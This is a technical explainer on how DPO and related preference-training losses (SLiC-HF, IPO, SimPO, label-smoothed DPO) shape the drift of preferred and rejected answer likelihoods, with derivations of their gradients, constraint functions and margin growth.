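# How DPO, SimPO and related losses limit the drift of preferred and rejected likelihoods

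## What is likelihood drift in preference training?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust the model's parameters to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It now has many variants, and developers still use it. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model family, the 70-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on a fixed dataset and then with online DPO, in which the model generates new answers during training. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained with online DPO only.

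Likelihood drift is any movement, up or down, in the probability of the better or the worse answer during preference training. With DPO and most of its variants, the loss that training minimizes falls whenever the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Both probabilities can still move far from where they started, and the better answer quite often becomes less probable.

### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

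A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. The vocabulary is large but finite: about 131,000 tokens for the models in *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small open-weight models from Mistral. At each step the network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix converts that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $a_i$, its probability is

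$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one, so a token can lose probability only if other tokens gain it.

The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything that comes before it:

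$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer. A product of several hundred numbers below one is inconveniently small, so researchers take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This sum is the answer's log-likelihood, measured in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by $e$ (about 2.72), and a drop of ten nats divides it by about 22,000.

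An answer's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be above zero, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.5, a 100-token answer has a log-likelihood of about −69 nats and a 200-token answer about −139, although the tokens in both are equally predictable. Some losses compare per-token averages for this reason. A large fall in an answer's log-likelihood can also be a small change per token. For example, a fall of 10 nats over 200 tokens averages 0.05 nats per token, which is equivalent to making each token about 5% less probable.

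### Preference pairs and the reference model

Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and raise the log-likelihood of those answers, token by token. This trains the model to imitate good answers, but the data contains no examples of what to avoid.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). The answers may come from an existing dataset or from the model itself, and the judge may be a person or another model. For *Ministral 3*, Mistral sampled two answers from the model being trained and used a separate reward model, a network that scores answers, to choose between them. Mistral automatically labeled any answer that got stuck in an endless loop as the loser.

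Two copies of the language model take part in DPO. One is the policy, the copy whose parameters change. The other is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training, and it gives a baseline against which to measure change. The standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

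To estimate the divergence, we draw answers from the policy, subtract each answer's log-likelihood under the reference model from its log-likelihood under the policy, and average the differences. If only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

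### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to human preferences and then train the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from the reference model. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

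where the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of departure. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it chase reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Some rearrangement turns the objective into a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution $\pi^*$, and since a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

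$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. Computing it is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer to the prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues then read the equation backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a reward, they solved for the reward under which a policy would be best:

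$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term becomes the implicit reward when the policy being trained replaces $\pi^*$. This reward is positive for answers that have become more probable since training began and negative for those that have become less probable. No separate reward model is needed.

What remains is to connect rewards to choices between two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

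$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The model is a simplification. For instance, it implies that people who prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, but real preferences are sometimes circular, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods.

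Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The quantity nobody could compute has gone. To write down what is left, let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the policy's log-likelihoods of the preferred and the rejected answer. The gap is $z_w - z_l$. The margin $m$ is the gap minus the same gap under the reference model:

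$$m = (z_w - z_l) - (z_w^{\mathrm{ref}} - z_l^{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Training maximises the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded preferences, which is the same as minimising its negative logarithm. For one pair, the DPO loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m).$$

When training starts from the reference model, the margin $m$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. As the margin grows, the loss falls towards zero more and more slowly. The magnitude of its slope, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, scales the update from each pair, so the updates shrink as well. Other losses have a different scaling factor.

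The subtraction that cancels $Z(x)$ also cancels any amount added to both $z_w$ and $z_l$. This leaves $m$ unchanged, so the loss has no term that fixes their common level. Although $\beta$ and the reference model remain in the final formula, they don't fix that level, because the loss contains only two answers per prompt, whereas the KL penalty in the original objective covered every answer the policy might produce. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but does not act on the policy while training is still moving toward it.

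### Three ways a margin can grow

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, sort the possible movements by what happens to each answer. Both log-likelihoods may rise, with the preferred answer rising faster. Both may fall, with the rejected answer falling faster. Or the rejected answer may fall while the preferred one holds its ground or improves. (They use the word "margin" for the plain gap, which is easy to trip over when reading them alongside other papers.)

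The numbers below are invented for illustration. The policy slightly favours the worse answer at the start, and training produces a margin of 10 nats in every case. The last column uses $\beta = 0.1$.

| | $z_w$ | $z_l$ | Gap | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −118 | −2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both rise | −105 | −113 | 8 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Both fall | −135 | −143 | 8 | 10 | 0.31 |
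| Only the rejected answer falls | −120 | −128 | 8 | 10 | 0.31 |

The last three rows have the same loss, but the preferred answer has become about 3.3 million times more probable in the first of them and about 3.3 million times less probable in the second. A developer has to log $z_w$ and $z_l$ separately to tell these outcomes apart, because the loss and the margin are the same for both.

Chen and colleagues found that DPO often lowered both likelihoods when training the open model Pythia-2.8B. With contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant that drops the reference model and adds a constant upward push on the preferred answer, both likelihoods could instead drift upward. They consider a third outcome, where only the rejected answer's likelihood falls, generally the best because it suppresses the bad answer and keeps the good one.

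### Drift and displacement

Some drift is intended, since training is supposed to make the rejected answer less probable. Researchers have worried about a narrower case, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the loss and the log-likelihood of the preferred answer both fall over training. Their definition applies to a single pair or to the average over a whole dataset. The two can disagree, because the preferred answer can become less likely in many individual pairs even when the average does not fall. In the table, only the "both fall" row is displacement.

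Displacement is not always harmful. A log-likelihood belongs to one exact string of tokens, and when that string loses probability, other strings gain it. If those strings are equally good responses, little changes for the user. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and a clear example comes from their smallest experiments. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt with "Yes" as the preferred answer and "No" as the rejected one. Averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to a low of 0.27. The probability rose notably for "Yes" with a space in front of it and for "yes" in lower case. The same mechanism can also cause real harm by moving probability to answers with the opposite meaning.

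There is also an argument that some decline is simply what one should expect. Rafailov and colleagues make it in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024). Take answers drawn from the reference model instead of the policy and average their change in log-likelihood. That average equals a KL divergence with a minus sign in front:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0.$$

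So answers sampled from the reference model must, on average, lose likelihood as soon as the policy departs from it. Developers commonly run SFT on the preferred answers just before DPO. This teaches the reference model to produce answers like them, and the preferred answers then tend to lose likelihood too. In runs without the SFT step, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the preferred answers stayed above zero. They also warn that the decline could cause over-fitting, because when all the answers in the data lose probability, it goes to answers outside the data, for which there are no preference judgements.

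Some developers now plan for likelihood displacement. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, notes that DPO alone can lower the likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected answers while its objective improves. The team therefore added an anchor term, an extra SFT loss on the preferred answer that keeps that answer's likelihood from falling.

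## What gradient do the losses share?

The DPO update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Without the shrinking, what remains is about the simplest loss anyone could write for a preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = -(z_w - z_l).$$

This loss is the negative of the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Minimizing it amounts to SFT on the preferred answer plus SFT in reverse on the rejected one. The loss has no minimum because it falls without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

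### What goes wrong without a constraint

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, trace the trouble with this loss to the softmax. Suppose each answer is a single token. The log-probability of token $i$ is its logit $a_i$ minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and its derivative with respect to its own logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_i}{\partial a_i} = 1 - \pi_i.$$

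The push on a preferred token therefore shrinks as training raises its probability, from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The push shrinks in the same way in SFT.

For a rejected token, the same formula makes the push grow as the token's probability falls, from 0.5 at probability 0.5 to 0.9 at 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.01. Mao and colleagues conclude that any fall in a rejected answer's likelihood accelerates further falls until the model collapses. Their argument has some merit, because many tokens in a fluent answer start out close to certain, and the push on a token that starts at 0.99 is about a hundred times larger by the time its probability has dropped to 0.01.

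However, $1-\pi$ never exceeds 1, so the acceleration soon fades. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, their two logits are the only parameters, and gradient descent lowers one token's log-likelihood in very small steps. If that token has probability $p$, its log-likelihood falls at $2(1-p)^2$ nats per unit of time. This speed is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 1.62 at $p=0.1$, and it levels off at 2, so under the softmax the log-likelihood ends up falling steadily rather than ever faster. The probability itself falls at a speed of $2p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at $p=1/3$ and then shrinks toward zero.

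The real fault is that the push never fades. This is easiest to see with the two halves of the loss back together. Two one-token answers to the same prompt share one softmax, so its denominator cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -(a_w - a_l).$$

The derivative is −1 for the preferred token's logit and +1 for the rejected token's logit, whatever their probabilities. For example, consider a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, where the first is preferred and the second rejected. The preferred half of the loss pushes the first logit up with strength 0.33, and the rejected half adds 0.67, because raising the first logit lowers the second token's probability. As the preferred token becomes more likely, the rejected half grows by exactly as much as the preferred half shrinks, so the total push doesn't weaken as it does in SFT. In longer answers, this balance is no longer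 exact after the first token on which they differ, because each answer then has its own context and its own softmax. From there, the push on the preferred tokens does fade as they become more likely, while the push on the rejected ones grows towards 1 and stays there.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues tried the unconstrained loss as a baseline called "unlikelihood". After training on summaries of Reddit posts, the model answered two sample prompts by repeating little more than the word "when". They left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless, which they attributed to the unconstrained lowering of likelihood. They kept it for an easier task, completing film reviews with positive sentiment, where they tried coefficients from 0.05 to 1 on the half of the loss that lowers likelihood. The two summarisation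 samples show that the model broke, but not whether the likelihood of rejected answers fell faster and faster or simply kept falling.

A later experiment suggests that a push that never fades does not always end this way. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) trained models with the loss $-m/2$, whose gradient is exactly half that of $\mathcal{L}_0$ because the reference model's terms in $m$ are constants. Training was less stable than in any comparable run with a fading push, which Kruzhilov attributes to the loss having no lower bound. Still, the linear loss was one of the two settings that best fitted held-out preference pairs. Training runs are finite, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end and cap very large gradients, so an unbounded loss may not do its full damage in practice. Kruzhilov's runs also trained only small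 added matrices (LoRA adapters) rather than the full network, which may have reduced the harm from such a loss.

### Deriving the shared form

The DPO family keeps the direction of the unconstrained update but slows it down. The score vectors $s_w$ and $s_l$ of the two answers are the gradients of $z_w$ and $z_l$ with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$. Each has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises the answer's log-likelihood fastest. The gradient of the unconstrained loss is $-s_w + s_l$.

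Now take any loss that depends on the two likelihoods only through the margin, $\mathcal{L} = \ell(m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $m$ is $s_w - s_l$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \ell'(m)\,(s_w - s_l) = C(m)\,(-s_w + s_l), \qquad C(m) = -\ell'(m).$$

Mao and colleagues write the gradients of most DPO-style losses in this form. The factor $C$, called the constraint function, is a single number for each pair that changes with the margin $m$. The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of $\ell$, so it covers both squared and logarithmic losses, which differ only in how $C$ varies with $m$.

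Conversely, a loss that always gives the two score vectors equal and opposite weights can depend only on the difference between $z_w$ and $z_l$, so, like DPO, it does not constrain their common level.

Within a single pair, $C$ changes the length of the update but not its direction (as long as $C$ is positive). From the same starting point, plain gradient descent on DPO and on the unconstrained loss would move the parameters the same way, and DPO would take a shorter step. A derivation in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) makes the link explicit. It starts from a simpler loss with a preference weight and treats that weight as a constant during differentiation, which yields the same gradient as DPO. In the notation used here, the simpler loss is

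$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = C \cdot \big(-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

So DPO is the unconstrained loss with a weight that the training program recalculates at every step. The same is true of online DPO, as long as the sampled answers stay fixed during each update.

$C$ multiplies both score vectors, so when it shrinks, it weakens the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one by the same proportion. Mao and colleagues describe $C$ as keeping the rejected likelihood from falling too far below the preferred one, which is accurate as a statement about the difference between the two likelihoods.

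### DPO's constraint function

For DPO, $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, which equals $\sigma(-t)$, so

$$C_{\mathrm{DPO}}(m) = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The sigmoid here has a plain meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the policy's implicit rewards, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability that the rejected answer would win. The update is therefore large when the policy disagrees with the recorded preference and small when it already agrees. (Readers who check this against *Direct Preference Optimization* should use the formula in the main text. The derivation in the appendix has the sigmoid's argument with the opposite sign, which would make updates grow as a pair separates.)

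With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the values are as follows.

| Margin $m$ (nats) | $\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $C_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.099 |
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

The push fades as the margin grows, over roughly $1/\beta$ nats. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5, which makes $\sigma(-\beta m)$ only 0.007 at a margin of 10 nats. $C$ never exceeds $\beta$, so the push stays bounded even on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. This bound comes from the logistic curve. Kruzhilov derives the constraint function for other statistical models of paired comparisons, and if a normal distribution replaces the logistic one, the push on badly misordered pairs grows without limit.

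A training step normally averages the gradients of a batch of pairs. Each pair has its own value of $C$, so $C$ does affect the direction of the average. In the table, a pair at −10 nats has about 15 times the weight of a pair at 30 nats. The batch update therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.

The constant $\beta$ in front of the formula scales the whole update, and the $\beta$ inside the sigmoid sets how quickly the update shrinks as the margin grows. All margins are zero at the start of training, so $C$ should be exactly $\beta/2$. To test the scaling, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, with plain gradient descent at values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.01. The size of the first gradient divided by $\beta$ was the same to within about 2% across that range.

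Most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient sizes. A constant factor in the gradient therefore cancels, and Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation is nearly complete for ordinary values of $\beta$, between 0.01 and 0.2. Adam should also partly offset a slow decline in $C$ that all pairs share. If every pair's factor shrinks tenfold over several thousand steps, Adam's divisor shrinks too, and the parameters keep moving. This rescaling doesn't change the relative weights of the pairs, so with Adam I expect the constraint function to matter mostly through which pairs it weights more heavily, while the learning-rate schedule strongly affects how far the policy moves.

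$C$ can also fade only after a margin has opened, which is hard for some pairs. Mao and colleagues give the example of "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7", which differ only in the last digit. The policy gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. Everything before that digit cancels, so the entire gap is $\log(0.8/0.05)$, or 2.8 nats. (They give 1.2 because they use base-10 logarithms.) Even if training created all of this gap, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ would still be 0.43 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the push would keep 86% of its initial strength although the wrong digit is already unlikely.

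The margin would have to reach 29 nats to cut the gradient's weight to a tenth of its initial value. With only one differing token, the odds between the two digits would have to change by a factor of about six trillion. A larger $\beta$ would reduce the weight at a smaller margin, but Mao and colleagues warn that the model would then learn too little from pairs with less overlap.

### How the margin grows for one pair

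How far does a brake like this let a pair separate? For a single pair, we can work out the answer. Let the training steps become very small, so that the parameters move continuously against the gradient (this idealisation is known as gradient flow):

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = C(m)\,(s_w - s_l).$$

The margin's rate of change is its own gradient, $s_w - s_l$, multiplied by this movement:

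$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (s_w - s_l)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = C(m)\,K, \qquad K = \lVert s_w - s_l \rVert^2.$$

The quantity $K$ measures how easily a change in the parameters can separate the two answers. The answers' shared opening tokens contribute equally to $s_w$ and $s_l$, so they cancel out of $K$. Kruzhilov obtains the same relation for ordinary training steps, where one step with learning rate $\eta$ widens the margin by about $\eta\,C(m)\,K$.

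Real training changes $K$ as the model moves. If we hold it fixed and insert DPO's constraint function, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{\beta K}{1 + e^{\beta m}}.$$

Multiply both sides by $1+e^{\beta m}$ and integrate from $m=0$ at $t=0$:

$$m + \frac{e^{\beta m} - 1}{\beta} = \beta K t.$$

Early on, while $\beta m$ is small, the left side is close to $2m$. The margin then grows in a straight line, $m \approx \beta K t/2$. Once $\beta m$ is well above 1, the exponential dominates and

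$$m \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\beta^2 K t\right).$$

From then on, the margin grows logarithmically with training time. With $\beta = 0.1$, each doubling of the training time adds about 7 nats. The table below compares this with a constant push at DPO's initial strength, $\beta/2$. One unit of time is the time DPO takes to reach 10 nats, so the figures do not depend on $K$.

| Training time | DPO margin (nats) | Margin with a constant push (nats) |
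|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 3.1 | 20 | 42 |
| 8.1 | 30 | 110 |
| 56 | 50 | 762 |
| 8,107 | 100 | 110,177 |

At first, DPO's sigmoid weight barely slows the growth of the margin between the preferred and rejected log-likelihoods, but by the time that margin reaches 50 nats, a constant gradient would have produced one about 15 times as large.

In this solution, a larger $\beta$ makes the initial push stronger but also makes it fade sooner. With $K$ fixed, the amount of training that brings a pair to 50 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ brings it to only about 16 at $\beta = 0.5$, because the push fades sooner. The same training brings the pair to 64 nats at $\beta = 0.01$, but to just 8 at $\beta = 0.001$, because the push is so weak from the start. A smaller $\beta$ therefore does not always produce a wider margin by the end of a run.

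Under DPO, the margin grows more and more slowly but never stops growing, because $C_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is positive at every finite margin. A near-zero loss also doesn't guarantee a sensible policy. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), the policies that minimise the DPO loss can include ones that give almost no probability to any preferred answer in the training set.

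The assumption that $K$ is constant is strong. In one of Kruzhilov's runs, with a Mamba-2 model and $\beta = 0.00001$, the size of the gradient rose from 0.000034 near the start of training to 0.2 at the end. The constraint function is an unlikely cause, because with such a small $\beta$ the sigmoid stays near 0.5 unless margins reach tens of thousands of nats. The score vectors must have changed. The logged figure covers a whole batch, so some of the rise may also come from the gradients of different pairs becoming more aligned. A real margin can therefore grow faster than logarithmically, and updates for other pairs will move it too. The one-pair solution describes how the constraint function slows margin growth much better than it predicts a training run.

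### Separate weights for the two answers

The form with a single $C$ covers losses that depend only on the margin. Chen and colleagues use a more general form, which covers any smooth loss that is a function of $z_w$ and $z_l$:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = d_w\,s_w - d_l\,s_l, \qquad d_w = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w}, \quad d_l = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}.$$

The gradient has two weights, called incentive coefficients. $d_w$ sets how strongly it pushes up the likelihood of the preferred answer, and $d_l$ sets how strongly it pushes down the likelihood of the rejected one. DPO sets them equal, with $d_w = d_l = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. An anchor term adds to $d_w$ alone. SimPO, a variant that compares per-token averages, divides each weight by the length of its answer.

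With two weights, the margin of a single pair changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = d_w\lVert s_w\rVert^2 + d_l\lVert s_l\rVert^2 - (d_w + d_l)\, s_w \cdot s_l.$$

If both weights equal $C$, this reduces to $CK$, which is nonnegative when $C$ is positive, so a sufficiently small step on one pair will not narrow its margin. Unequal weights don't guarantee this. For example, SFT on the preferred answer alone ($d_l = 0$) narrows the margin whenever $s_w \cdot s_l$ is larger than $\lVert s_w \rVert^2$, because it then raises the rejected answer's log-likelihood faster than the preferred answer's.

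Equal weights also have a cost, which shows up in the sum of the two log-likelihoods. For a single pair it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(z_w + z_l)}{dt} = C\left(\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - \lVert s_l\rVert^2\right).$$

The average of the two log-likelihoods falls if the rejected answer has the longer score vector and rises if the preferred answer does. These lengths depend on the model and the data. A positive constraint function can slow this movement but cannot reverse it.

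## How do the constraint functions differ?

DPO's push on a pair weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Some other losses stop pushing at a set separation, and two of them, IPO and DPO with smoothed labels, push the two answers back together beyond that point. The losses also measure separation differently. DPO and IPO use the margin $m$, which starts at zero for every pair. SLiC-HF uses the policy's own gap and SimPO uses the per-token gap, so some pairs start training already well separated and others far in the wrong order.

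### SLiC-HF

SLiC-HF, short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, has the simplest constraint function, a step. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarisation models at Google with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - (z_w - z_l)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_a \mid x).$$

The first part is a hinge. While the gap is below the threshold $\delta$, the hinge falls by one for each nat the gap grows, so $C = 1$. Once the gap reaches $\delta$, the hinge is flat and $C = 0$. A pair with a gap of −40 nats gets the same weight as a pair just below the threshold, whereas DPO gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order.

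Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1 nat, which is small for whole answers, since the gap between two long answers can easily be tens of nats in either direction before training. The hinge does not push a pair that starts at 40 nats, but it pushes one that starts at −40 at full strength until the gap has risen by 41 nats. It does not pull a pair back if the gap overshoots $\delta$. If updates for other pairs later bring the gap below $\delta$, the hinge pushes at full strength again.

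The second part of the loss is an anchor term with weight $\lambda$. It was meant to keep the policy near the SFT model without holding a second copy of that model in memory. In the original experiments, the anchor answer $y_a$ was either the target summary from the SFT data or the best of eight summaries sampled from the model itself, so it was not necessarily the preferred answer of the pair. The choice between these two anchors made little difference. Later papers usually write the anchor term with $y_w$ in place of $y_a$. The weights are then $d_l = C$ and $d_w = C + \lambda$, so the loss still pushes up the likelihood of the preferred answer after the hinge term reaches zero.

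Zhao and colleagues also found that a constraint on the gap can leave the model's outputs free to drift. When they trained on human-labelled pairs whose summaries came from other models, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer instead of converging to a stable length. Training on pairs sampled from the model itself did converge. They suspect that the other models' summaries were so unlike the model's own that separating those pairs did little to control what it wrote.

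### IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) came out of a criticism of DPO. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the probability of that preference is 1, which the Bradley–Terry model gives only when the difference in reward is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for departing from the reference model.

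Small samples of raters often look unanimous, even if true unanimity is rare. A pair with only one judgement always looks unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer an answer, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which DPO's objective measures preference. In effect, it maximises the log odds of winning, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that an answer wins. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log odds, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. IPO uses $q$ itself (hence "identity"), which cannot exceed 1. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from a fixed distribution. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with $q(y)$ as the reward and $\tau$ as the price of departure:

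$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{q(y)/\tau}.$$

The margin between any two answers under this policy is the difference between their values of $q$, divided by $\tau$, and it cannot exceed $1/\tau$.

To train on recorded pairs, IPO fits the margin to the outcomes by least squares. A pair listed with the winner first has an outcome of 1 and a target of $1/\tau$. The same pair listed with the loser first has an outcome of 0, a target of 0 and a margin of $-m$. Averaging the two squared errors gives

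$$\tfrac12\left(m - \tfrac1\tau\right)^2 + \tfrac12 m^2 = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, so training can ignore it. What remains is the usual IPO loss, which also appears in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). Its constraint function is a straight line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad C_{\mathrm{IPO}}(m) = 2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - m\right).$$

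For IPO, $C$ starts at $1/\tau$ when the margin is zero and falls to zero at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 nats for $\tau = 0.1$. Beyond that margin $C$ is negative, so the update lowers the likelihood of the preferred answer and raises that of the rejected one. The update grows as the margin moves further past $1/(2\tau)$.

For a single pair trained in very small steps, with $K = \lVert s_w - s_l\rVert^2$ held fixed as in the DPO calculation, the margin follows

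$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2K\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - m\right), \qquad m(t) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\left(1 - e^{-2Kt}\right).$$

If a pair is trained alone with very small steps, its margin approaches the target without crossing it, whereas DPO's margin grows without limit. In practice the margin can overshoot, because steps are larger and updates for other pairs also move it. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the target by $1 - 2\eta K$, so the margin crosses the target when $\eta K$ is above 0.5 and moves further away with each step when $\eta K$ is above 1. DPO does not diverge in this way, because the gradient of its loss with respect to the margin never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude.

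The straight line also has no upper bound for pairs in the wrong order. With $\tau = 0.1$, a pair at −50 nats has a $C$ of 110, which is 11 times the starting value. Under DPO, $C$ never exceeds twice its starting value. A few badly ordered pairs can therefore dominate an IPO batch, which may be a drawback if some of them are labelling mistakes.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) instead criticizes IPO for giving every pair the same target margin. Training pushes two answers of similar quality further apart than the preference justifies, and it stops too early when one answer is clearly better. The target is uniform partly because each pair has only one label. If several people judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose the first answer, the average squared error is smallest at a margin of $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and 80% agreement, the target would be 3 nats instead of 5.

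IPO, like DPO, controls only the difference between the preferred and rejected log-likelihoods, so both can rise or fall together, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes.

### DPO with smoothed labels

Label smoothing gives DPO a finite target with a smaller change. It treats each recorded preference as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$:

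$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

Differentiating with respect to $m$ and changing the sign gives

$$C(m) = \beta\big(\sigma(-\beta m) - \varepsilon\big).$$

This is DPO's constraint function lowered by the constant $\beta\varepsilon$. It starts at $\beta(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon)$ and crosses zero at

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

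With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin stops growing at about 22 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 46 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Smoothing also resolves the objection about unanimous preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference in reward is infinite only when the probability of winning is exactly 1, and smoothing caps that probability at $1-\varepsilon$.

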